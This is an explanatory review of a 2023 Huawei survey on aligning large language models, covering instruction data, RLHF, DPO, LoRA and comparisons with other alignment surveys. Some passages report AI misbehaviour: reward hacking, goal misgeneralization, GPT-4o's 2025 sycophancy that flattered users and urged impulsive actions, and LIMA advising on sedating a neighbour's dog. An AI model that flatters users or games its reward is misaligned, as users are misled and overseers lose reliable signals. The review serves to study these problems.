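# "Aligning Large Language Models with Human: A Survey" (Huawei Noah's Ark Lab, 2023)

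## What the survey is and where it stands among surveys of alignment

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reviews the methods that turn a raw language model into an assistant that does what people ask. The nine authors worked at Noah's Ark Lab, the AI research laboratory of the Chinese technology company Huawei. They posted the paper on 24 July 2023, about eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and five months after Meta released LLaMA, the family of models that most systems in the survey build on. In those months dozens of groups were making their own assistants, often with little money, and the survey reads like a manual for them, covering where to get training data, how to train, and how to tell whether the training worked.

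### The basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This first stage of training is called pretraining. A pretrained model continues the text it is given, even when the user wants an answer. Given the line "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?", it may well produce a second question about carpets, because on many web pages one question follows another. This can happen even if the model has learned enough to give a good answer.

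Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the simplest remedy, means collecting instructions and continuing to train the model on them. The survey uses "instruction" for an input paired with the response the model should give, though in ordinary speech and some other papers the word means only the input. Training on these pairs raises the probability that the model gives to each token of the desired response. The weakness of SFT, according to Wang and colleagues, is that the model is trained only on the best response, so the data doesn't show how a good answer differs from a slightly worse one.

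Preference data provide that information. A judge, usually a person, looks at two or more responses to the same input and records which is better. Comparing responses is also less work than writing a good one from scratch, as Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* for tasks such as summarising a book. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which can score any response. The reward model stands in for the judge, who could never read everything the language model writes during training.

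Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts these pieces in order. The survey follows the version that OpenAI published in 2022 for its InstructGPT models, which has three stages:

1. Developers fine-tune the pretrained model on a set of good instructions.
2. People rank several responses to each input, and developers train a reward model on the rankings.
3. The fine-tuned model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The survey treats proximal policy optimization (PPO) as the standard algorithm for this.

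A reward model only approximates human judgement, so if the last stage of training optimizes the score hard enough, higher scores stop meaning better outputs. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model Alignment*, warn that the model may produce gibberish that the reward model rates highly. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model's outputs drift from those of the starting model.

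### Three problems and three answers

Wang and colleagues organise the field around three practical difficulties. Good instructions are costly because people have to write or check them. Training is expensive, and PPO in particular is hard to implement and keep stable. The usual benchmarks, which have fixed answers, don't adequately measure how a model handles open-ended requests.

To address the cost of data, the survey lists several sources. Developers can convert the test sets of older language-processing research into instructions, hire annotators, or have a strong model write the data, as in Self-Instruct, where a model expands a small set of human-written tasks. For training, the survey reviews methods that update only a small share of a model's parameters and offline methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which learn from a fixed set of comparisons and so need no reinforcement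 learning stage. For evaluation, it covers open-ended test questions and LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers.

The paper ends with five research directions: finer management of instruction data, alignment in languages other than English, comparison of training methods under a fixed budget, data generation with a person in the loop, and evaluation that splits the work between people and LLM judges.

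The authors marked the paper "work in progress" and called the field rudimentary. The citation entry on their project page still lists the 2023 preprint, not a journal or conference version.

### What Wang and colleagues mean by alignment

The abstract lists three faults of language models: they misunderstand instructions, may produce biased content, and state invented facts. The proposed remedy is alignment with "human expectations". A reader who knows the subject can see all three faults in the answer itself. None of them concerns what a system might do when nobody is checking, or why it answers as it does.

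Of the three problems named in the abstract, the survey deals almost entirely with the first, models misunderstanding human instructions. On invented facts, it briefly mentions tools that measure factual accuracy. Its paragraph on bias, in the discussion of evaluation, is about LLM judges, which tend, for example, to favour whichever answer they read first, and not about the biased content mentioned in the abstract.

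The survey has no section on safety, deception or the oversight of capable systems. Its reference list omits *Constitutional AI*, the 2022 paper in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic had a model criticise and revise its own answers against written principles. It also omits Anthropic's other well-known paper of that year, on training a "helpful and harmless" assistant from human preferences. The survey's table of 27 aligned models lists data from that second paper as training data for two of them, but Wang and colleagues don't discuss the question of harmlessness that the work was meant to address.

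The authors knew of more safety work than the survey covers. Their public reading list on GitHub includes *Constitutional AI*, a safety preference dataset (BeaverTails), a paper on the open problems and fundamental limits of RLHF, and several safety benchmarks that the survey does not cite, among them CValues, TrustGPT and Latent Jailbreak. The list partly makes up for the omission but does not change the survey's definition of alignment, since these are a handful of well over a hundred entries and most of the rest are about getting models to follow instructions.

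### Three other surveys of the same year

At least three other teams surveyed alignment in 2023, and each drew the boundary somewhere else.

Yao and colleagues, at Microsoft Research Asia, ask what a model should be aligned with and rank three answers. The lowest is human instructions, where the goal is for the model to complete the tasks people give it. The next is human preferences, where the model must also do the task in a way people like, by being clear, informative and inoffensive. The highest is human values, meaning an account of what is good and what ought to be done for humanity as a whole.

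They give two reasons for going beyond preferences. Preference data record what people liked in particular cases but not why, so a model has to infer the rule from a limited number of examples. The judges are also biased and sometimes contradict each other, so the model may behave differently on two nearly identical questions. Explicit principles might avoid both problems.

Yao and colleagues use a scale with three levels: instructions, preferences and values. They refer readers to the Huawei survey for more detail on instructions, the lowest level. Instructions are the survey's main focus, but it also covers preferences, since much of its training chapter is about RLHF and DPO, which are methods for learning preferences. It does not cover values.

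Shen and colleagues at Tianjin University use a different distinction, taken from the older literature on AI safety. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that rewards what people value. Inner alignment means making sure that the trained system pursues that objective, rather than some other goal that produced the same behaviour in training. Shen and colleagues name the Huawei survey among five recent reviews that focus on outer alignment and often overlook inner alignment and interpretability, the study of how a network works internally. They write that outer alignment "represents only a fraction of the entire alignment landscape".

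The criticism is accurate and can be taken further, because Shen and colleagues also subdivide outer alignment. Most existing methods, including RLHF, depend on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. As models take on tasks that people cannot judge, this feedback becomes unavailable. Shen and colleagues separately discuss scalable oversight, a family of proposals for extending human supervision to such tasks. The Huawei survey has no section on these proposals, so it covers only one part of outer alignment, though a large and well-tested one.

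The surveys also differ in how they cover evaluation. Shen and colleagues have sections on factuality, ethics, toxicity, and stereotype and bias before one on general ability. Wang and colleagues sort their fixed-answer benchmarks into general knowledge, reasoning and coding, so a model could do very well on all of them and still be harmful.

Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, start furthest from the Huawei survey. They argue that AI systems bring serious risks, that misaligned systems are a significant source of those risks, and that alignment research addresses that source. They give alignment four objectives (robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality) and divide the work into "forward" alignment, which trains systems to be aligned, and "backward" alignment, which gathers evidence on whether they are and governs them accordingly. The work covers four areas: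 learning from feedback, learning under changed conditions, assurance and governance. Nearly everything in the Huawei survey's training chapter would fall under the first.

Ji and colleagues treat two failures as central. The first is reward hacking, in which a system scores highly on the measure its developers chose but does badly on what they cared about. The second is goal misgeneralization, in which the system learns the wrong goal even though the reward was right. Their example of the second is the video game CoinRun. When researchers moved the coin at test time, the trained agent still played skillfully but often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

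### Is the narrow definition a mistake?

There is a decent case for using "alignment" to mean following instructions, as Wang and colleagues do. The word had no agreed meaning. Shen and colleagues write that the field had no consensus on its key concepts and that people used terms like "AI alignment" and "value alignment" interchangeably. One popular definition, from the researcher Paul Christiano, counts a system as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what the person wants. Following instructions is at least close to that, though "trying" refers to something inside the system, which the Huawei survey never examines.

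The narrow definition also has the advantage of being testable. A developer in 2023 could count how often a model followed an instruction and use the result to compare two training methods. Much of the work outside that definition had no comparable test. Shen and colleagues concede that many proposals on inner alignment and interpretability were still theoretical or only thought experiments. Omitting them is partly excusable in a survey for people who wanted to train a model right away.

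The finer categories are also hard to apply in practice. Ji and colleagues consider a model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless that still sometimes gives a harmful answer. It may have learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, or the reward may have been wrong because the people who labelled the data gave high marks to helpful answers even when they were harmful. The output looks the same in both cases. Shen and colleagues likewise advise against a strict division into outer and inner alignment. A survey that deals only with behaviour does not need the distinction.

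The most important objection, which none of this answers, is that some of the problems the survey omits arise within the process it describes. Reward hacking is the clearest case. The third stage of RLHF includes a penalty because models exploit errors in the reward model. Wang and colleagues mention the penalty in a sentence on "over-optimization", then move on to the difficulty of running PPO. A reader learns that the penalty exists, but not that reward hacking is one of the main open problems in the field.

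Sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, is an even harder problem for a definition of alignment based on expectations. If alignment means answering as people expect, a sycophantic answer may count as a success because it satisfies the user. Ji and colleagues cite evidence that sycophancy, untruthful answers and deception get worse as models grow, which would be a reason to address the problem early.

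The definition is adequate for deciding what a training manual should cover. It does not justify concluding that a model that follows instructions well is safe to rely on, though the word "alignment" encourages that conclusion. Wang and colleagues never explicitly draw it, but they do not warn against it either.

### How far it has been taken up

The survey's most visible continuation is its reading list on GitHub. According to *awesome-llama*, a listing from Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, the reading list had 739 stars and 32 forks (copies that other users make to work on) in November 2026. Users star a project to bookmark it, so the figure suggests that a fair number of people found the list useful, but it doesn't measure scholarly influence. Yufei Wang, the first author, made 46 of the list's 49 recorded changes. The list is not very active now, with only one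 change in the past year and no news entry since 31 July 2023.

Citations are better evidence if we look at how the citing authors use the paper. Shen and colleagues cite the survey twice, both times in a list of other reviews. Yao and colleagues also cite it twice, once in passing and once to refer readers to it for detail. The second citation makes real use of the survey, because it saves them from covering the topic again. But neither team follows its structure, since both built their surveys around questions that Wang and colleagues had not asked.

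Some later surveys also run from data through training to evaluation. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Ruili Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers the sources and formats of human feedback, then how preferences are modelled, used and evaluated, in that order. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because developers do the work in this order and anyone describing it from start to finish would probably arrive at something similar. The 2024 survey also takes preferences as its subject throughout, whereas the Huawei survey starts from instructions.

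Yuxin Jiang's doctoral thesis at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), resembles the survey in much more than its headings. Like the survey, it divides alignment into data collection, training and evaluation, and it defines an instruction as a pair of prompt and response, in the same notation. Its background chapter splits benchmarks into those with fixed answers and those without, sorts the fixed-answer ones into knowledge, reasoning and programming, and covers many of the same tests in the same order. In the knowledge group, for instance, both works begin with the English exam set MMLU and continue with the same four Chinese counterparts in the same order. Both then divide evaluation into grading by people and grading by LLMs.

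Yuxin Jiang changes some of what his thesis takes from the survey. He sorts data collection by how automated it is, from human-written to fully automatic, and adds training methods that came after 2023. He also replaces the definition of alignment. He starts from Christiano's formula and makes it precise by defining a system as aligned with a person if it ranks one action above another whenever the person does. This is more exact than "human expectations", and it can cover values as well as instructions.

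Close collaboration explains the likeness. In the thesis, Yuxin Jiang thanks Yufei Wang and Xingshan Zeng, two of the survey's authors, as collaborators, and lists joint papers with at least seven of the nine. Influence also ran the other way, since the survey's table of models already included Lion, an earlier system of Jiang's that became a chapter of the thesis. So the survey's plan did shape a later work, but adoption by a close colleague is weaker evidence of reach than adoption by strangers would be. The thesis does not list the survey in its bibliography, so a citation index would miss the connection.

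## How alignment data is collected

Wang and colleagues sort instruction data by whether it comes from people or from strong models, such as GPT-4, that were more capable than the one being trained. These categories overlap, because a conversation counts as human data if a person wrote the questions, even if ChatGPT wrote every answer.

### Instructions from people

The cheapest source of human data in 2023 was the labelled test sets from older language research, which developers converted into prompts and responses using templates. The survey gives an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the original record, the premise describes a choir singing joyous songs at a church, the hypothesis is "The church has cracks in the ceiling", and the label is "Maybe". An annotator writes a template that asks whether the premise implies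 the hypothesis and offers "Yes", "No" and "Maybe" as answers. A program then fills in the premise and hypothesis from each record and uses the label as the response.

One template can convert a whole benchmark dataset into instructions, so developers can produce millions of them. But benchmarks test narrow skills, often with questions that few users would ask a chatbot, and a model trained only on them may handle open conversation poorly.

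Developers who wanted more natural requests had to get people to write them. The software company Databricks had its employees write the 15,000 prompts and responses in its Dolly dataset, and told them not to use the web or AI-generated text. More than 13,000 annotators in the OpenAssistant project produced over 10,000 dialogues by writing opening prompts and replying as either the user or the assistant. They also ranked the replies, so the corpus can be used to train a reward model as well as for SFT.

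ShareGPT was a website where people uploaded ChatGPT conversations they found interesting, so collecting this data required no annotators. Vicuna, an early assistant based on LLaMA, was trained on 70,000 of these conversations.

### Self-Instruct and its descendants

People who write instructions by hand tend to think of the same popular tasks. Yizhong Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had a language model do most of the writing. Their method works in a loop:

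1. The authors and their labmates write 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. These form the starting pool.
2. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model, and shows them to the model, which adds new ones.
3. The model decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with only a few possible answers. It has 31 sorted examples to go by.
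4. The model writes an input and an answer for each instruction. For classification tasks it picks the answer first and then writes an input to fit. Otherwise the inputs come out lopsided: for a task about detecting grammar errors, the model mostly wrote correct sentences.
5. The program filters the results. It rejects a new instruction if its similarity to any existing one reaches 0.7 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. It also removes tasks about images, duplicates, and inputs that appear with conflicting answers.
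6. The surviving tasks join the pool, and the loop starts again.

The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. One author checked a sample of 200 and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable, and only 54% of the cases had no errors in any part.

Fine-tuning GPT-3 on its own output still improved its performance. On 119 test tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions (SuperNI), a large collection of rewritten language benchmarks, its ROUGE-L score rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100, just behind the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model that OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations. Yizhong Wang and colleagues suggest that even the faulty examples mostly had the right format or were partly correct, which was enough to teach the model to follow instructions.

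"Aligning Large Language Models with Human: A Survey" misidentifies the model used in Self-Instruct, which was GPT-3 rather than ChatGPT. GPT-3 had had no instruction training, so the most interesting part of the result is that a raw model improved by learning from its own output, with no stronger model to copy. The survey also seems to report, in a garbled sentence, that Self-Instruct data beat SuperNI's training data on the SuperNI test. GPT-3 trained on the SuperNI data scored 49.5 on that test, almost ten points higher than with Self-Instruct data. Self-Instruct clearly did better on a different test of 252 requests closer to what users want, such as help with emails, where the people who wrote the requests graded the answers.

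Yizhong Wang and colleagues also had a stronger OpenAI model rewrite all the answers, and the model trained on the new answers did 10% better. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford used a strong model from the start. They gave the same 175 seed tasks to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, simplified the loop, and got 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on them took three hours and cost less than $100.

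In a blind comparison on the Self-Instruct test requests, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. This is weak evidence that the models were equally good, because the five judges were students who had built Alpaca and they compared single answers. Taori and colleagues report that Alpaca often hallucinated, even compared with its teacher, text-davinci-003. It gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which has not been the capital since 1974.

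Alpaca's method was cheap enough that instructions became the limiting factor. Models repeat themselves when asked to invent things. The survey cites a study in which ChatGPT told thousands of jokes but used only 25 distinct patterns. *WizardLM* (Xu, Sun et al., 2023) adds that people also struggle to write difficult instructions. Its method, Evol-Instruct, has a model rewrite an existing instruction step by step into harder ones. Some rewriting prompts ask for more depth, such as added constraints or more reasoning, and others ask for a wider range of topics. For example, adding constraints might turn a request for a pasta recipe into a request for one without dairy that takes twenty minutes and feeds thirty.

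Human judges preferred Xu and colleagues' model to ChatGPT on the hardest part of a test the team had designed itself. With GPT-4 as the grader, the model reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's level on 17 of 29 skills. Both results support training on harder instructions, but the test was built around complexity, which gives an advantage to a model trained on complicated requests.

Other groups focused on the quality of the answers. Microsoft researchers prompted GPT-4 to explain its reasoning and trained Orca on the explanations. Dromedary's developers put 16 principles in the prompt, with worked examples of how to choose the relevant ones. To train Lion, Yuxin Jiang's team used a strong model to compare the student model's answers with the teacher model's, and kept only the instructions on which the student still did worse.

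Self-Instruct produces only single exchanges, so generating conversations required a different method. To create training data for Baize, researchers took questions from websites such as Quora and had GPT-3.5 play both user and assistant for four turns. This is easier than waiting for people to upload their chats, but GPT-3.5 limits how varied the simulated user can be.

### How much data is enough

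By mid-2023 several groups suspected that most of this data was unnecessary. Wang and colleagues cite figures of about 8,000 instructions, 6,000 instructions, and the best 9,000 of Alpaca's 52,000. The studies behind these figures measured different things, so they are not estimates of the same quantity. The figure of 6,000 is also wrong.

The figure of 8,000 examples comes from AlShikh, Daaboul and colleagues (2023), in *Becoming self-instruct*. They trained a classifier to tell whether a response reads like an answer or like a continuation of the user's text, and scored each model by the share of its responses that read like answers. Raw LLaMA 7B scored 0.34. During fine-tuning, the 7B and 13B models' scores levelled off between 0.9 and 0.95 after about 8,000 examples.

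The classifier doesn't measure the quality of an answer, and AlShikh and colleagues call a high score necessary but not sufficient for a chat model. They also found that adding a short cue to the end of the prompt raised LLaMA 7B's score to 0.75 without any training. So these models needed roughly 8,000 examples to learn to answer, but a cue could produce much of that behavior without training.

The survey cites *LIMA* (2023) for the figure of 6,000, but in that paper Zhou, Liu and colleagues used exactly 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing instruction collection. They then fine-tuned the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, on these examples without reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared the resulting model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems.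 They rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and better overall than those of a LLaMA model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues explain this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment only teaches it which format to use with people. They support it with experiments on a smaller LLaMA model. Training that model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the grades ChatGPT gave its answers, but filtering the examples for quality raised the grades by half a point on a six-point scale.

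LIMA's other results are harder to reconcile with "less is more". With no conversations in its training data, the model lost track of the user's requests within three exchanges in 6 of 10 test chats. Adding 30 dialogues raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%, so the model had been missing a particular kind of data. The thousand training examples also taught LIMA to sound like an assistant without teaching it to decline reliably when it should. Only 13 of them showed a full or partial refusal, and LIMA responded safely to only 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent. When a user asked how to slip something undetectable into a neighbour's dog's food, it discussed doses of a sedating antihistamine.

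In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of all 52,002 examples in the Alpaca data from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. LLaMA models trained on this subset beat Alpaca on four sets of test requests, with GPT-4 as judge, and the smaller model took 14 minutes to train instead of 80. GPT-4 might share ChatGPT's biases, so human evaluation is an important check. Three human judges preferred the filtered model on 63 of 160 prompts and Alpaca on 33, with 64 ties.

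The survey reports this result correctly, but 9,000 is only the number of examples that passed the threshold. When Chen and colleagues trained on 3,000, 6,000 and all 9,000 of these examples, the largest set did best. About 6,000 were enough to match Alpaca, which may be where the survey's mistaken figure for LIMA comes from. Filtering produced answers that people and GPT-4 preferred, but the discarded data had some value, since the models trained on all 52,000 examples scored about two points higher on the MMLU exam questions.

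### Managing and mixing the data

The survey's first research direction is how to control the quality of instruction data, order it for training, and mix different kinds. Six of the survey's nine authors covered these questions in a second survey, *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Zige Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), which they later extended with work from 2024.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human* observes that different abilities need different amounts of data. In one study it cites, general helpfulness improved quickly with the first 1,000 or so examples and slowly after that, while mathematics and coding kept improving as the data grew. This would explain why LIMA, which tested mostly everyday requests, found no benefit from more data. However, Yunjie Ji and colleagues found the reverse with Chinese instructions. More data helped with tasks such as summarising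 and extracting information, but hardly at all with mathematics and code. Zige Wang and colleagues report the conflict without resolving it.

The evidence on mixing different kinds of instruction data is also unsettled. Combining mathematics, code and general instructions improved performance when the amounts were small but reduced it when they were large, possibly because the different kinds interfered with each other. One proposed remedy is to train on specialised data first, then on general data with a little of the specialised data mixed in so that the model retains those skills.

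The first survey gives a much more definite rule on mixing. According to Wang and colleagues, making about half of the instructions programming tasks improves reasoning without harming conversation. They credit this to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, in which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) studied what to do when ordinary text for pretraining runs out. They trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens and replaced part of the text with Python code. Replacing up to half did no harm across 19 language tasks, and two of the tasks, one of them a reasoning test, improved as soon as any code was included. The experiment involved no instructions or conversations, so a developer who follows the survey's advice would be relying on a result about a different stage of training. The second Huawei survey correctly cites the same paper under pretraining.

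They also describe better tools for judging a dataset. One, InsTag, uses ChatGPT to attach detailed tags to each instruction. Diversity is then the share of all known tags that the dataset covers, and complexity is the average number of tags per instruction. But Zige Wang and colleagues say the field has no accepted measure of diversity, and they still list the order of training data and the separation of conflicting data as open problems, so the open questions are largely the same as in July 2023.

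That list now includes removing harmful and biased text, which the first survey left out. Filtering toxic text out of pretraining data makes a model less likely to produce it but worse at recognising it. The filters also tend to remove text that is written in dialect or mentions minority groups, along with the abuse.

### Languages other than English

Only five of the 27 aligned models in the survey's table cover a human language besides English. Wang and colleagues want to know whether the methods above work in other languages, particularly those with little training data, and whether alignment in one language carries over to another.

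Developers usually created instruction data in languages other than English by translation, in one of two ways. They could translate an English instruction and have a strong model answer it in the new language. The answer may then reflect the culture of that language's speakers, but in 2023 its quality was often lower because strong models had learned mostly from English. Or they could have the model answer in English and then translate both the instruction and the answer, which gives better text but loses the cultural detail. The Bactrian-X dataset, which covers 52 languages, was built the first way, using Google Translate.

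More instruction data cannot fix a model that processes a language poorly. LLaMA's vocabulary contained fewer than 1,000 Chinese characters, and its tokenizer split any other character into raw bytes. The first character of the word for "philosophy" took three tokens. The term for "artificial intelligence" took four, compared with one in a tokenizer built for Chinese. Longer inputs make a model slower and more expensive to run. Before alignment, the developers of Chinese Alpaca added 20,000 Chinese words and phrases to the vocabulary and continued pretraining. They first trained only the word embeddings, then trained a small set of extra parameters as well.

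Whether questions are translated before or after they are answered, they still come from English data, so the model learns to answer English speakers' questions in Chinese or Swahili. The survey does not discuss this weakness. Finding out what speakers of other languages want to know requires collecting questions from them.

### Letting users choose what to ask

Wang and colleagues admire ShareGPT because its users decided for themselves what the model should write, whereas annotators usually respond to tasks that someone else has set. At least nine of the 27 models in the survey's table used the data, and in an early comparison of instruction datasets, it did well across a wide range of tests. Wang and colleagues conclude that people are still a key factor in alignment quality and call for other ways to involve them.

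The argument conflates two choices that ShareGPT users made. They chose the questions, which made the data varied and realistic. They also chose which conversations to upload, which favours entertaining or impressive answers over correct ones. Zhou and colleagues had encountered the same problem while collecting data for LIMA. They found that witty and sarcastic comments on Reddit often get more votes than serious ones, so they picked their Reddit examples by hand.

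On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

User ratings were part of the cause. ChatGPT users can mark a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the update added a reward signal based on those marks. In passages quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. The company had already admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

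Users' approval also helped the update pass OpenAI's checks. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some testers had thought the model seemed slightly "off", but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. Users rated the new version well in trials against the old one, and OpenAI went ahead with the update. Users' preference for agreeable answers affected both the training and the test that should have caught the problem.

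The episode counts against the broad idea that more human involvement means better alignment. Users know best what they want to ask, but they are often poor judges of whether an answer is true or good for them, especially when it agrees with them. The episode doesn't show that the survey was wrong about ShareGPT, because developers used those conversations as examples to imitate, while OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a score to maximise, which encourages reward hacking. OpenAI said afterwards that it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help when users come to regret a flattering answer, but not when they never find out it was wrong.

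## How models are trained on instructions and preferences

Supervised fine-tuning makes the most direct use of instructions. At each position in an example response, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce

loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the input and yₜ is the t-th token of the response. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6.

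The formula does not include a worse answer to compare with the example, and most of the survey's training chapter covers ways around that limitation.

### Reinforcement learning with PPO

In the last stage of RLHF, the model writes its own responses and learns from their scores. Training tries to increase the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to response y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under the fine-tuned model it started from. The term after the minus sign is the penalty for drifting from that starting model, and β sets its strength. With β = 0.1, a response that has become a thousand times more likely loses about 0.7 points. The logarithm's average over the model's responses is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty compares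 the two models' output probabilities, although Wang and colleagues describe it as comparing their weights.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that the loss in true quality from training on a flawed reward model grows as the reward model's errors get larger and as the penalty gets weaker. They also show that averaging several reward models reduces this loss. Raising β, which strengthens the penalty, only partly solves the problem, because a very strong penalty keeps the model from improving much.

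PPO is hard to run because it needs several models at once: the model being trained, a slightly older copy that generated the current batch of responses, the reward model, and a value model that predicts the score a half-finished response will get. PPO uses that prediction to work out which tokens did better than expected. It also clips the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities to limit how much each batch can change the model. Developers have to tune all of this together, and *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that PPO is sensitive to those settings. Generating new responses is also slow and takes about 60% of the computing, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

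RAFT (reward ranked fine-tuning) keeps the reward model but drops PPO. The current model answers a large batch of instructions, the reward model ranks the answers, and only the top 1/k are used for another round of SFT. With 800 answers and k = 8, the model trains on the best 100, and then the cycle repeats. RAFT is much easier to run than PPO, but it has the same limitation as SFT because the model learns nothing from the 700 discarded answers.

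Picking the best of several answers is still surprisingly effective. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest reward that any method could reach for a given amount of drift. On a safety task and a summarisation task, writing N answers and keeping the best came close to that limit, while PPO fell well short. However, the user has to wait for N answers every time. RAFT tries to avoid this wait by training the model on the selected answers, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues' result doesn't show how much of the benefit remains after such training.

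### Why DPO needs no reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning, which they set out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The derivation has four steps:

1. The penalised objective above has a known best solution, π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response.
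2. Solving that equation for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x). So a model's probabilities already imply a reward.
3. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, puts the chance that a judge prefers answer a to answer b at σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels.
4. What remains contains only probabilities that the developer can compute. Training puts the current model π in place of π\* and makes the recorded preferences as likely as possible.

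For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, this gives

loss = −log σ( β [ log π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) − log π(b|x)/π₀(b|x) ] )

The Huawei survey omits the first minus sign in this formula, though the original paper includes it. Training minimises the loss, so a developer who copied the survey's version would teach the model to prefer the worse answer.

For example, suppose β = 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer from −22 to −20 while lowering that of the rejected answer from −24 to −27. The preferred answer has gained 2 and the rejected answer has lost 3, so the margin is 5. Multiplying by β gives 0.5, and the loss is −ln σ(0.5) ≈ 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start, when the margin was 0. Under the model's implied reward, the probability that a judge would pick the preferred answer has risen from 50% to 62%.

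The loss depends only on the margin. It would be the same if the preferred answer had fallen from −22 to −23 and the rejected one from −24 to −30, even though the model would then be less likely to give the good answer. Some developers add the SFT loss to prevent this. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* and saw no benefit, apparently because the preferred answers in their runs hadn't lost much probability.

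Yufei Wang and several of the survey's other authors later worked on DPO with Yuxin Jiang, in a project that became part of Jiang's thesis. They observed that the two answers in a pair often differ in many ways unrelated to quality. So they had a model improve the rejected answer, using the preferred one as a guide, and then trained on pairs in which the improved version was preferred to the original rejected answer.

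### Longer rankings and feedback in words

DPO compares two answers at a time, while PRO (preference ranking optimization) uses a whole ranked list. PRO trains the model to pick the best of all n answers, then the second best from the remaining n − 1, and so on. RRHF also takes a list, but it only corrects pairs in the wrong order, where the model gives a worse answer a higher probability than a better one. Its ranking loss is zero once the order is right, whereas DPO keeps widening the gap. Unlike DPO, PRO and RRHF don't compare the model with its starting point. Both add the SFT loss to keep the model stable.

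Wang and colleagues contrast RRHF with an earlier study in which the KL penalty worked best, and conclude that models of different sizes need different ranking strategies. This inference is weak because the earlier study didn't differ only in using smaller models, with at most 2 billion parameters. It also had no real preference data and ranked answers by their similarity to a reference text.

Chain of Hindsight turns preferences into ordinary text. Each training example contains a good and a bad answer to the same input, labeled as such, and the model learns to predict both. At test time, the developer adds the label for a good answer to the prompt. In the classification by Jiang and colleagues, this would be preference-conditioned fine-tuning, while DPO, PRO and RRHF are contrastive methods, which make better answers more likely and worse ones less likely. Chain of Hindsight instead teaches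 the model to write bad answers under a different label, without making them less likely in general.

### Training fewer parameters

All of these methods can update every parameter in the model, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction. A layer that computed W₀x now computes W₀x + BAx, and training changes only A and B.

A 4096 × 4096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B is 4096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4096, so only 65,536 numbers are trained, 0.4% of the number in the full matrix. QLoRA saves more memory by storing the frozen weights in 4 bits each, so a 65-billion-parameter model can be fine-tuned on one 48 GB graphics processor.

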